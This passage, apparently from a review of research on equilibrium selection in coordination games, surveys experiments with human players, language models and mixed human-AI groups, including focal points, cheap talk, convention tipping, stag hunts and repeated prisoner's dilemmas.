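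*Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* found that people matched on the prominent label more often as the prize grew if both players got the same amount, but that a larger prize made no difference if the payoffs were unequal.

*Focal points in experimental bargaining games* explains why researchers vary the labels in these experiments. People who choose an equal division of money may just like equality, but hardly anyone has a preference for the letter X. The weakness of labels in unequal games is therefore a real limit on focal points. It also suggests that announcing a common data format for AI agents will work less well if companies have already invested in different formats.

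### Talking before choosing

*Cheap talk*, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and bind no one, can overcome a high belief threshold. In the 1992 game where the risky choice paid 1,000 and the safe one 800, Cooper and colleagues let some pairs send messages first. Devetag and Ortmann report that coordination failure remained significant when only one player could announce a plan but disappeared when both could. After a one-way message, the receiver knows the sender's plan, but the sender must still trust the receiver to believe it. With a threshold of 0.8, the safe choice is better for a sender who is less than 80% sure that the receiver will make the risky choice.

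One-way messages work better than two-way messages in the Battle of the Sexes. If one person announces "football", the other does best to go along, whereas two simultaneous announcements may clash. So the choice between one-way and two-way messages depends on whether the parties lack trust or disagree about the goal. An AI agent may be able to settle which of two formats to use just by announcing its plan. To persuade a user to rely on it for something risky, it may also need information about what the user intends.

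Robert Aumann questioned such messages in 1990. In the stag hunt where a hare hunter gets 3 if the other player hunts stag and 2 if the other hunts hare, even a player who plans to hunt hare wants the other to hunt stag. That player would also announce "stag", so the message should persuade nobody. Players in Cooper's game had no reason to mislead each other, because the safe choice paid 800 whatever the partner did. Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton tested Aumann's argument in 2001, with inconclusive results.

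### Recommendations from outsiders

Developers and regulators are often third parties who can recommend an outcome but cannot enforce it. Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio tested such recommendations in 1992. People tended to follow a recommendation that picked among equally good equilibria. They were less willing to follow one when another equilibrium paid everyone more or divided the money more equally.

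John Duffy and Nick Feltovich (2010) found a similar limit in the game of chicken. Their players received private recommendations from a random device, much as a traffic light shows each side whether to go. People usually followed the recommendations if these formed a correlated equilibrium that paid more than the game's ordinary Nash equilibria, but often ignored them if the correlated equilibrium paid less. So people may ignore a signal if they would be better off without it, although in theory pedestrians should obey even the traffic light that favours cars nine times out of ten.

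Richard McAdams and Janice Nadler (2005) also used a game of chicken, to test McAdams's theory that law can work partly by making one outcome stand out. In some groups, a third party suggested which player should go and which should yield, with no penalty for ignoring the suggestion. The suggestion moved players towards the outcome it named, even though they had opposite interests. A spinner that picked the suggestion at random also had an effect, which supports the theory because the players had no reason to respect a spinner. Suggestions from a person worked better, and equally well whether that person had earned the role or got it by chance.

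An arbitrary signal can prevent collisions even though one side loses by it, at least among students playing for small sums. This is useful for a developer but slightly worrying, because the same mechanism would work for a company that published a rule in its own favour, as long as the rule left people no worse off than having no rule.

### Temporary incentives and slow growth

If nobody trusts a recommendation, a developer could pay people to try the better outcome for a while. Jordi Brandts and David Cooper (2006) studied this with "firms" of four employees, who each chose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. Employees lost 5 points for each hour they worked, and everyone in the firm received a bonus for each hour worked by whoever worked least. The bonus started at 6 points an hour, and most firms fell to low effort. The experimenters then raised it to 8, 10 or 14 points.

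With a bonus of 6, extra effort pays only if the chance that the three others will match it is above 5/6. At 8 the threshold is 5/8, at 10 it is 1/2, and at 14 about 0.36. Any increase in the bonus helped, but large increases helped no more than small ones, so these thresholds alone don't explain what people did. The change itself may have signaled that it was time to try again. When the bonus later fell, firms that had reached high effort mostly stayed there.

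This is surprising after Van Huyck's experiment, where high effort vanished as soon as it became costly again. To choose high effort, someone in a group of 16 must be about 95% sure that each other member will too, compared with about 94% in Brandts and Cooper's firms after the bonus returned to 6, so group size does not explain the difference very well. A more likely explanation is what people learned while effort was high. Van Huyck's students had chosen 7 when it cost nothing, which revealed little about what they would do when it was costly. Brandts and Cooper's employees had seen one another take a costly risk and be rewarded for it. If this explanation is right, a subsidy that makes an AI tool free to try will create less lasting trust than one that only makes a real commitment more attractive.

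Groups can also build trust by starting small. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination*, Weber used the minimum-effort game with every payoff reduced by 40 cents. Because pairs coordinate well in this game and large groups don't, Weber began with pairs and gradually added people who had seen how the group played. Some groups kept up high effort at sizes where it normally collapses. The method depends on newcomers knowing the group's history and on the group growing slowly enough to keep up high effort after each addition. This is a practical reason to release a system to a small community first.

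### Overturning a settled convention

People rarely abandon a convention that works, but bad luck can make them doubt it. In *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, Ballard and Boosey gave two players two platforms each. Two of the four combinations were compatible, but neither player knew in advance which ones. If a pair discovered a mismatch, exactly one player had to switch, because they would be incompatible again if both did. Switching cost money, so each player preferred that the other do it. When compatible platforms always succeeded, players who knew they had a mismatch switched about as often as theory predicted, and less often when switching cost more.

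Once a pair had succeeded, nearly everyone kept the same platform. But in a second version, compatible platforms sometimes failed by chance, and some players then switched even though an earlier success had proved that the platforms matched. Players were more likely to switch after several failures in a row, but experienced players made this mistake much less often. An assistant that makes occasional random errors could disrupt a good working arrangement in the same way.

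Damon Centola and colleagues (2018) tested how many committed players it takes to replace a convention. In ten online groups of roughly 20 to 30 people, random pairs tried to give the same name to a face in a photograph, earning money when they matched and losing some when they did not. After each group had settled on a name, people working with the researchers began to insist on a new one. These committed players made up between 15% and 35% of a group. The old name survived when their share was below about a quarter, but above that, most or all of the other players usually switched.

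If people had simply made the best reply to a random partner, the committed players would have needed to be about half the group. People remembering only their last few meetings can explain why a quarter was enough, because a short run of partners who use the new name may convince someone that the group has changed. A quarter of the group is 33 committed players for every 100 ordinary ones. The 2013 imitation model predicted a tipping point of 21 per 100, which is the right order of magnitude for a game where both names have the same payoff.

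The figure is not a general law, because both names in Centola's experiment were equally good and players lost little by trying the new one once. In a stag hunt with a threshold of 2/3, a minority would probably have to be larger to move the group to stag, but could be smaller to move it to hare. Neither prediction follows from Centola's data, because those groups never had to choose between a safe convention and a risky one.

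### When the partner is a machine

People in these experiments knew or believed that they were playing with other people, usually students from the same university. They could assume that a partner found the same things obvious, felt the same temptation and would also lose money if coordination failed. They might not assume any of this about an AI system, so a person who trusts a fellow student at a threshold of 0.6 might trust a machine less, or more. Centola's committed players also looked like ordinary participants, so we can't infer from their success whether a quarter of a population could change a convention if everyone knew that quarter were machines.

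The payoffs in the minimum-effort game allow one prediction about groups that include machines. Suppose 14 of the 16 players are machines that always choose 7, and the two people know this. For choosing 7 to be worthwhile, each person then needs only 50% confidence that the other will choose 7, instead of 95% confidence in each of 15 people. But a single machine that always chooses 1 makes it pointless for anyone to choose more, however much the people trust each other. In tasks that depend on the weakest contribution, one badly designed agent can therefore cause harm that many well-designed agents can't repair.

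## Language models in coordination games

Two copies of the same language model give the same answer far more often than two people do, which helps them when they need to agree but hurts them when they need to differ. They do less well in a stag hunt when they can't exchange messages, and in groups whose members must adjust to one another.

### Agreeing and differing

The *coordination index* is the probability that two players drawn at random from a group made the same choice. If m of the n players choose an option, that option adds m(m − 1)/(n(n − 1)) to the index. Suppose ten players choose among five places, and six choose Florida, two Nevada, one Colorado and one Ontario. The index is (6 × 5 + 2 × 1)/(10 × 9), or about 0.36. Multiplying by the number of options gives a *normalised* index of about 1.8, which makes questions with different numbers of options easier to compare. Players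 who chose at random would average 1, and players who all agreed would score 5.

Ballestero and colleagues used this index, which they call the agreement rate, to compare 301 people in the United States with 16 language models. They asked twelve open questions, such as asking players to name a city or a colour. Some players could give any valid answer, some had to match the answer of a random partner of their own kind, and some had to give a different answer from such a partner. Each model answered every question 50 times under each instruction. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

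| | Any valid answer | Asked to match | Asked to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 3.5% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

People agreed more than twice as often when they tried to match, while copies of a model agreed mostly because their answers were already similar. Three of the 16 models matched less often when they were supposed to match. Copies of Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, agreed 89% of the time when any answer would do and 79% when they were supposed to match. The prompts may explain part of this, because the matching and differing prompts included an instruction to think thoroughly and the prompt for any valid answer did not.

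When the models had to give different answers from each other, they avoided obvious answers but often chose the same unusual ones. About a third of the letters they chose were Q, and Kyoto and Ulaanbaatar each made up a sixth of the cities. Copies of Gemma 3 agreed at least 92% of the time, whatever the instruction.

The models can vary their answers more than this. When Ballestero and colleagues had them list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, two copies agreed only 12% of the time. Changing the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, helped less. Lowering it made copies agree more under all three instructions. Raising it made them agree somewhat less, but the change was not statistically significant, and people were still better at giving different answers. A developer who wants assistants to send users to different restaurants would do better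 to give each assistant its own random number.

Describing the partner as an identical copy or as a person changed the models' written reasoning, but on average it moved agreement rates by two percentage points or less. The models could still be adapting their choices to people, because agreement rates don't measure which option the copies choose. If every copy switched from Toyota to Ford when told its partner was a person, the copies would still agree with each other as often as before.

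The experiment never paired a person with a model, but the published answers give a rough estimate of how well such pairs would coordinate if neither side adapted to the other. These figures are slightly too low because they include only the five most common answers on each side.

| Question | People's top answer | Models' top answer | Two people match | Person and model match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
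| Flower | rose, 84% | rose, 94% | 71% | 79% |
| Colour | blue, 60% | blue, 82% | 45% | 54% |
| Letter | A, 73% | E, 50% | 54% | 37% |
| City | New York, 50% | Paris, 53% | 31% | 26% |
| Car maker | Ford, 47% | Toyota, 98% | 30% | 23% |
| Disease | cancer, 51% | influenza, 33% | 29% | 12% |

A model would be a better partner than another person when the category is flowers or colours, because it gives the popular answer more reliably, but a much worse one when the category is diseases. A model's consistency is useful even when people wouldn't expect its usual answer, since a person who knew that models answer Toyota could match them 98% of the time.

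### What stands out to a model

Models have more trouble when the obvious answer depends on culture. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* gave more than 20 models the multiple-choice Amsterdam and Nottingham questions from an earlier study by Bardsley and colleagues, and compared the models' answers with those people gave in that study. Each model answered each of the 28 questions 90 times, with the options in three orders. When they had to coordinate, the main group of models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

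One reason may be that language models favour central options. On the Nottingham questions, the model GPT-oss-120B tended to choose options that were central in some way, while people also chose options that were extreme or one of a kind. Another language model sorted the options into these categories, so the result depends partly on how that model classified them.

The same study ran two GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More effort did not improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote a long argument and then picked the first option on the list. Picking the first option works if all players see the same list, but here the order varied. The result fits the earlier level-k example, in which another step of reasoning on both sides did not help.

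Changing the prompt worked much better. Asking for the option most culturally relevant to people raised the models' normalised index to the human level or above on both sets of questions, although asking for the option most salient to people had little effect. This is an easy fix for a developer who knows which culture the users share. The human answers came from two European cities more than a decade ago, so the same prompt might work less well elsewhere.

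The study also used the *Bargaining Table*, a game with a conflict of interest. Two players sit at different places on a nine-by-nine board with disks of various values. Each player privately assigns every disk to themselves or the other player. If they agree about a disk, the player they both named gets its value, and if they disagree, each loses 20% of its value. Any division they agree on is an equilibrium, so with five disks there are 32 equilibria among 1,024 combinations of choices. The board's layout makes one equilibrium stand out, in which each disk goes to the nearer player.

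The models played against choices that students had made in a 2020 experiment by Mizrahi and colleagues. GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a simple program that gives each disk to the nearer player. With the plain prompt, students averaged 32.0 points against GPT-oss-120B and 18.8 against the smaller GPT-oss-20B, while both models earned about 28.5. The larger model's better coordination therefore benefited almost only the students. Prompting the larger model to be greedy reduced its score to 27.3 and the students' to 31.5. Because the students' choices were fixed, these results don't show how people would respond to a greedy model over time.

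In a more practical test, models guessed where missing hikers had been found, using maps from 65 real searches. This resembles Schelling's parachutist puzzle, although a lost hiker may not be trying to meet anyone. The best of four prompts about hikers' likely behaviour reduced the average error by only 11 metres across all the searches, but by 170 metres, from 2,580 to 2,410, in the 36 cases where the hiker was found near a landmark or another conspicuous feature. However, the model that selected those cases was given the place where each hiker was found, which a rescue team would not know in advance.

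### Stag hunts, messages and lessons

Questions like these don't test trust, because every match is equally good. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including two stag hunts and two versions of the Battle of the Sexes. One stag hunt had the payoffs used earlier, with a belief threshold of 2/3, and the other had a threshold of 3/4. Akata and colleagues had reported that earlier models coordinated poorly in the Battle of the Sexes. In Affonso's tests, models matched their partner in 62% to 85% of rounds across six coordination games, with no clear difference between developers.

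This score counts two hare hunters as a match just as it does two stag hunters, so it can't be used to tell which equilibrium the models reached. It also includes matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other wants not to. The nine strongest models played only against fixed strategies, such as always choosing the same option, so their scores measure how well they adapt to those strategies rather than how they would coordinate with each other.

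*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) reports how often models hunted stag. Four models played together for three rounds. Each got 10 points if all four hunted stag. Otherwise, those who hunted stag got nothing. Those who hunted hare always got 3 points. Hunting stag therefore gives a higher expected score only if the chance that all three others hunt stag is above 30%. If the others choose independently and are equally likely to hunt stag, each must do so with a probability above about 67%.

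When the four models came from different developers, they never hunted stag without communicating, but did so 48.3% of the time when each could first send the group one word. They usually sent "stag", which worked better than vaguer words such as "together". A hare hunter in this game gains nothing by misleading the others, so the messages were easier to believe than in the stag hunt that Aumann criticised.

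The result is promising but weak. It comes from a pilot study, and the paper does not give the number of trials. In groups made up of two pairs of related models, the rate of stag hunting was 52.2% without messages and 50.0% with them. Yet the paper reports that these groups earned a perfect 30 points each when they could send messages, which is possible only if everyone hunted stag in every round. That contradicts the 50.0% rate.

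Madmoun and Lahlou then tried to teach cooperation through a series of games. The final game lasted ten rounds. In each round, four players received 20 tokens each and could put some into a pot, which grew by 60% and was shared equally. A player got back only 0.4 tokens for each one contributed, so each player did better by keeping their tokens, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Players could also pay one token to take three from someone else.

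Before this game, some groups played short prisoner's dilemmas and a simpler version of the pot game. After each stage, another model wrote a lesson about what had happened, and the experimenters added it to the players' prompts. One lesson recommended defecting from the first round. Groups that received all the lessons earned 153.6 tokens per player, less than the 200 they would have earned by keeping everything and never punishing anyone. Groups that had no preparation earned 211.7. Groups that played the same series of games but received only bland advice earned 251.1, which suggests that the lessons lowered earnings, rather than the earlier games.

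These lessons were text in a prompt, so the experiment does not show what training on the same games would do. But it suggests a danger for agents that keep written notes between tasks, because a lesson that was correct in a short game can ruin the outcome of a longer one.

Messages raised contributions to the shared pot from 48% to 71% of players' tokens, but average earnings fell from 184.4 to 127.5 as players exploited and punished those who had signalled cooperation. Contributions reached 100% when the pot was multiplied by four. In a four-player game, however, this means that a player who contributes a token gets one token back and loses nothing. The paper's check on stronger models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, used this fourfold version, so it shows that messages can coordinate such models when cooperating loses them nothing, but not that messages can overcome an incentive to defect.

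### Groups that must share an adjustment

Some tasks require players to do different things without being told who does what. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) studies a game in which 2 to 17 players each submit a number, aiming for a total that matches a hidden target. After each round, players learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in some games by how much. They never see each other's numbers, and the game lasts at most 15 rounds. Any set of numbers that adds up to the target is an equilibrium. The paper compares LLMs with human players from an experiment that Roberts and Goldstone published in 2011.

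Suppose three players are together 30 short of a target. If each adds 10, they hit it, but if each tries to fix the whole error, they overshoot by 60. Human groups corrected about 77% of the error on average, whereas groups of models corrected about 139%. If these rates stayed constant, an error of 100 would shrink to about 1 after three rounds in the human group and to about 6 in the group of models, which would alternate between overshooting and undershooting the target.

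When people in groups of two or three knew the size of the error, they needed 4.3 rounds on average. With the same information, the models needed between 5.0 and 11.3, depending on the model and prompt. Small groups of models often did better than people when told only "too high" or "too low", but the models made much less use of the more precise information than people did.

People also improved over successive games, while most of the models did not. In human groups of ten or more, about a fifth of the players kept the same number for an entire game, which no model ever did. These committed players helped their groups because, with fewer people changing their numbers, the others could control the total more easily.

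Copies of one model have particular difficulty with this because the same feedback tends to make them all change their numbers at the same time. But Maini and colleagues found that neither mixing different models nor encouraging players in the prompt to take on consistent roles helped. A developer could avoid the problem by assigning roles directly, for example by letting only one agent change its number in each round.

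### How conventions form and change

Groups of models can form conventions that no one assigned. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired agents at random and had each choose a name from a shared list. The game was much like the one that Centola and colleagues ran with people. The agents remembered only their own recent meetings, and their prompts did not mention a wider population. Groups of 24 to 200 agents still settled on a single name.

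Some names became the convention more often than others, even when individual agents initially showed no preference between them. A slight tendency to switch to one name after a failed match could produce this effect, because each switch makes that name more common in other agents' memories. Testing agents individually would therefore not reveal which convention a population will adopt.

The researchers also added committed agents that always used a different name, and once there were enough of them, the whole population switched to it. The number needed depended on the model and on which name was already established, so Centola's figure of about a quarter for people does not apply to language models. As in Centola's experiment, the names were equally good, and an agent risked little by trying a new one.

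### From test games to deployed agents

Many models have probably encountered short abstract games like these in training. Affonso replaced words like "cooperate" with neutral letters, but a model could still recognise a famous set of payoffs. When models had to match in Ballestero's focal-point experiment, 79% of their answers were the number 1, which was also the favourite in Schelling's well-known trial. People in Ballestero's experiment preferred 2. If the models were drawing on the literature, that would help them match each other but not people who have never read it.

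The prompts in these experiments also differ from the instructions that deployed assistants receive. In their stag hunt, Madmoun and Lahlou told each model that its "sole objective" was to maximise its personal score. A company's assistant is usually told to help a user, follow rules and protect the company, and its choices have real consequences. The models' failure to hunt stag without messages may therefore be due as much to the prompt as to the models themselves.

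Results for one model may not hold for its successor. In Affonso's cooperation games, which include prisoner's dilemmas and shared pots, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50% of the time and the later GPT-5 Mini only 6%. Among Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3. An update could therefore make a cooperative model uncooperative, and people who had learned to trust the old version would discover the change only when they lost out.

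Averages can also hide when a model stops cooperating. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. The two models would have looked almost the same in a test that ended after nine rounds. The exact percentages are uncertain because Affonso ran only one trial per condition for these models.

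Newer systems have since overtaken the 2024 and 2025 models used in most of these experiments, so the specific answers and cooperation rates are the results most likely to be out of date. The difficulty that copies of the same model have in choosing different options should last longer, because it comes from their being copies rather than from a lack of ability.

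## People and machines in the same game

A person may refuse to cooperate with a machine because they doubt it will cooperate, or because they would rather take advantage of it. Only doubt is a matter of equilibrium selection, because confidence in a partner is a reason to cooperate in a stag hunt but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Experiments with people and machines have found both motives. A short conversation can remove much of the doubt. The wish to take advantage differs between countries and seems to depend on whether people would feel guilty about it.

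### Taking turns with GPT-4

A couple playing the Battle of the Sexes every week can take turns, choosing football one week and ballet the next. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested whether GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would do the same over ten rounds. If both players chose the same option, the one who preferred it earned 10 points and the other earned 7. If they chose differently, neither earned anything. Against a simple program that alternated between the two options, GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so they matched in half the rounds. GPT-4 averaged 5 points a round and the program 3.5, while taking turns would have given each 8.5.

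The ten-round game has many equilibria. The players can take turns between the football and the ballet, always go to the football, or always go to the ballet, and in each case neither gains by choosing differently from the other. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the next choice of the program it was playing with, it was right from round 5 onwards, but it did not act on its predictions.

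They then had GPT-4 write down its prediction before each choice. With this prompt, GPT-4 began to alternate at round 5 and matched the program in 80% of rounds. The prompt did not work reliably, and when the two players swapped roles they matched in only 30% of rounds. Two copies of the alternating program never matched in ten rounds, because each began with the option the other preferred and both then switched every round.

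The same prompt helped people in one of two games. Akata and colleagues recruited 195 participants online and paid them £3 plus up to £2 depending on their score. Each played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of a prisoner's dilemma. They were told that their partner might be a person or a machine, but it was always GPT-4. Some participants played against GPT-4 with the prediction prompt and others against GPT-4 without it. In the Battle of the Sexes, the prompt led to more matches and raised people's scores. The scores were about 80 times as likely if the prompt had an effect as if it had none. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly but people's scores did not change.

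Without the prompt, GPT-4 behaved much like a committed player, and a person who noticed this did best to give in and accept 7 points a round. Taking turns gives that person 1.5 points more per round and GPT-4 1.5 less, so the prompt can make the outcome fairer as well as prevent mismatches. People were also more likely to mistake GPT-4 for a human when it had the prompt. The experiment therefore can't show whether they coordinated better only because GPT-4 adapted to them or partly because they thought they were playing with a person.

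### Talking before playing

The largest effect in these experiments came from conversation. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 students played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2, a much newer OpenAI model. The students knew when their partner was an AI. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got nothing. After every round there was an 80% chance of another. Each student played seven such games and was paid 8 pence a point for one of them, picked at random. Students earned £14.89 on average, including £5 for turning up.

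| Partner | Conversation | Students | Rounds in which the student cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 54 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Once, before the game | 72 | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Another student | Before every round | 54 | about 77% |

Belief thresholds help explain the jump from 49% to 84%. Suppose a student is choosing between permanent defection and *tit for tat*, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last choice. Two players who both use tit for tat expect 150 points each. A defector expects 105 against tit for tat and 85 against another defector, while a tit-for-tat player who meets a defector expects 68. Tit for tat is therefore the better choice for a student who thinks the partner is more than 27% likely to be using it too.

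GPT-5.2 mostly played tit for tat. Even without conversation, it cooperated in the first round of at least 98% of games. A student who always defected against it gave up about 45 points, or £3.60, in a game of average length. Yet without conversation, students cooperated in only 50% to 65% of first rounds, depending on the game. When cooperation broke down in those games, the student had almost always defected first.

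The payoffs and GPT-5.2's opening behaviour were nearly the same in every version, so the conversation must have worked by changing how the students played. Without conversation, some students learned to cooperate from experience, and the share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. This fits the idea that talking quickly gave students the confidence that others gained slowly by watching the machine play. Promises may also have helped. Students almost always kept a promise to cooperate but carried out threats to punish only about half the time.

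One weakness in the design is that the students who talked to GPT-5.2 were in Lancaster, while those who played it in silence and those who played each other were in Birmingham. A difference of 35 percentage points is probably too large to be explained by the change of university. The AI's 8-point advantage over a human partner is less certain, particularly as it was no longer statistically clear in the last three games. Students also had 120 seconds a round to talk to the AI but only 40 to talk to each other.

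The students' strategies also differed. Among those who could talk before every round, about 40% of students with a human partner seemed to play tit for tat, while none of those with the AI did. About 40% of the students with the AI seemed to cooperate whatever happened. But these two strategies look identical until someone defects, and fewer than one in six rounds with the AI came after a defection. The students may have been just as ready to retaliate against the AI but had few chances to.

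Jacob Crandall and colleagues reported a similar effect in 2018, before language models could hold a conversation. According to Anwar and Georgalos, machines in that research could only send prewritten phrases, but these roughly doubled mutual cooperation and brought it to about the level of human pairs. They also cite Niszczota and colleagues (2025), who found that talking raises cooperation with language models in games played once. If talking works in a prisoner's dilemma played once too, it must also make people more willing to give up the gain from defecting.

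### How fast the machine adapts

A developer can also change the outcome by changing how fast a machine responds. Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, asked people to keep a circle on a screen as small as possible by moving a cursor. The circle's size was the person's cost, and it depended on both the cursor's position and an AI's action. The AI kept adjusting its action in small steps to reduce a different cost, and the researchers varied the size of those steps. Thirty people played each version in 25-second trials.

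When the AI adapted slowly, people ended up near the game's Nash equilibrium. When it adapted fast, they ended up near a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player (here, the person) leads by choosing with the other's best reply in mind. Nobody had told participants to lead, or even that the AI was adapting to them, but they could discover how to lead by moving the cursor. With a slow AI, a person who makes a small movement sees what happens if the AI stays where it is, so someone who keeps improving ends at a best reply to the AI's current action. With a fast AI, the person sees the result after the AI has replied, and so learns which position gives them the best result once it has.

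By the researchers' cost formulas, the person's cost is about 0.21 at the Nash equilibrium and −0.07 at the human-led outcome, while the AI's cost is the same at both. A faster AI could therefore lower the person's cost without raising its own.

This game has only one Nash equilibrium, so the AI's speed moved people between two different kinds of solution. In a game of chicken, the same outcome can be both kinds of solution. If a car instantly makes its best reply to whatever a pedestrian does, the pedestrian can lead by stepping out, and the result is the Nash equilibrium in which the pedestrian crosses. The car's reaction speed would then determine which Nash equilibrium they reach. Isa and colleagues did not test a game of that kind, and a pedestrian who overestimated how fast the car reacts would face far worse consequences than someone who misplaced a cursor.

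In a second experiment, participants also saw a grid of shaded dots showing what the cost would be at nearby cursor positions if the AI kept its current action. This moved their choices back towards the Nash equilibrium, which is worse for them. The dots were misleading because the AI would change its action in response to theirs.

Developers can also choose how randomly a system behaves. In 2017 Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis placed bots in networks of people who had to coordinate. According to the summary in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026), bots in central positions that behaved somewhat randomly improved coordination across the whole network. This is probably because an occasional random choice breaks up an arrangement that suits one neighbourhood of the network but prevents the rest from coordinating. Mistakes helped the simulated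 learners in a similar way, by letting them discover what a stag was worth.

### What people expect of a language model

People with no experience of a machine have to predict how it will play. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) measured these predictions by having 72 students play a guessing game. Three players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. Two thirds of the average can't be more than 67, so nobody should guess higher. If nobody does, nobody should guess above 44, and so on down to zero, the only equilibrium. A low guess therefore suggests that a player expects the others to reason through many steps.

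Each student played once against two other students and later once against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess was 29 against students and 23 against the models, and the share who chose zero rose from 4% to 15%. Of the eleven students who chose zero against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to it. Four thought the models would cooperate by all choosing zero and sharing the prize, although agreeing on any other number would have split it just as well.

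Part of the difference may come from practice, since everyone played the students first. Excluding the one session that began with the three-player game against students shrinks the gap in average guesses from 6 points to about 4, which is no longer statistically significant. The students were also wrong about these particular models. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 had both answered 50, so any lower guess would have beaten them.

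The game has only one equilibrium, so it can't show whether people would settle on a different one with a machine. It does suggest that some people initially trust a model's reasoning more than a fellow student's. In a stag hunt, that trust may lead a person to choose stag if they expect the machine to work out which equilibrium is best for both, or hare if they expect it to guard against risk.

### Taking advantage of cooperative machines

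In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) found that people expected AI partners to be as cooperative as humans but cooperated with them less than with humans. People withheld cooperation only when it benefited them, and they felt guilty about exploiting humans but not AI. The research included nine experiments using four classic games and a new one, according to *Ophelia Deroy*, a NOMIS Foundation piece about one of the researchers.

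A *trust game* separates this motive from doubt about whether the other player will cooperate. The first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or hand the decision to the second player, who can take 70 points for each of them, or 100 for themselves and nothing for the first player. The first player should hand over the decision only if they think the chance of a fair response is above 43%. The second player chooses after the first has already cooperated, so someone who takes the 100 points from a machine does so because they are less willing to share with it.

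*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan, who played this game or a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with 604 people in the United States from the earlier research. Each person played once, for a bonus of up to ¥200 or $2. Americans cooperated less with the AI than with humans, while people in Japan cooperated equally with both. Americans felt bad about exploiting a human but not a machine, while the Japanese participants felt much the same about either. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted that people in Japan would exploit the machine too, though perhaps less.

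This makes it unlikely that exploitation is a fixed human response to machines, but two countries are too few to show what causes the difference. The Japanese data also date from the summer of 2021, before most people had talked to a chatbot like today's, so attitudes in either country may have changed.

In both games, someone who is certain that the machine will cooperate earns more by choosing selfishly, so none of this is equilibrium selection. In a stag hunt, the selfish choice would earn that person less, so people who exploit machines only for gain should be willing to cooperate with one they expect to cooperate. Repeated play also protects a machine that retaliates. GPT-5.2 answered defection with defection, often until the game ended, so students who tried to take advantage of it earned less.

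### Telling people that their partner is a machine

If people treat machines worse, a company might prefer not to mention that its negotiator or driver is a machine. Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues studied this temptation in 2019 with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to Atella-Suri and Kube, bots got more cooperation out of people than other people did, but the advantage disappeared when participants knew they were playing a bot. Where the law requires disclosure, a company can't keep that advantage by staying silent.

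A similar penalty can apply to language models. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (PsyPost, 2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT made decisions on behalf of another participant, using that person's answers to a short survey about their preferences. In all five games, including a stag hunt, people cooperated less when they knew that ChatGPT had made the choice. They expected it to be selfish and unfair, so they protected themselves, and both sides lost money.

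In the stag hunt, this is equilibrium selection in the strict sense. People who would have hunted stag with a partner they trusted chose the safe option because they doubted the AI. Atella-Suri and Kube describe what appears to be the same experiment, by Fabian Dvorak and colleagues, and add that cooperation did not fall when people were unsure whether an AI was deciding. This pessimism is hard to reconcile with the finding by Karpus and colleagues that people expect AI to be as cooperative as humans. Karpus and colleagues told their participants that the AI was being developed to reason like a person, which may explain the difference.

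In groups, it may not matter whether people are told that a member is an AI or a human. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put three people and one bot in each group, and told some groups that the bot was an AI and others that it was human. Each group played ten rounds of a shared-pot game like the one that Madmoun and Lahlou gave to language models. Players received 100 tokens a round and got back only 0.375 for each one they put into the pot. The bot contributed everything, nothing, or the group's previous average.

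The label made no detectable difference to how much the 236 participants gave. The results rule out an average effect of more than 5 tokens in either direction. What people gave depended mainly on what they and the group had given in the previous round. After the pot game, each person played one prisoner's dilemma with a member of the group, and the label made no clear difference there either.

Participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the bot had done or be less generous to it without also hurting two people. The stakes were also tiny, with 100 tokens worth less than 7 pence. Members of a group influenced one another, so the sample is closer to 80 groups than to 236 independent people. The experiment provides good evidence that one labelled machine does not spoil cooperation in a small group, but little evidence about pairs, where a person knows exactly whom they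 are cheating.

The students who talked to GPT-5.2 also knew what it was and still cooperated in more than four rounds out of five. In Ishowo-Oloko's repeated game, the label mattered even though people could see how the bot played, which suggests that a label can matter even when people have other information to go on. Talking to a machine may reduce the label's effect more than watching it play does, or people may have become more used to machines since 2019. No single experiment has yet varied both disclosure and conversation with the same model and payoffs, which would be needed to test these explanations.

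### When AI helps people play against each other

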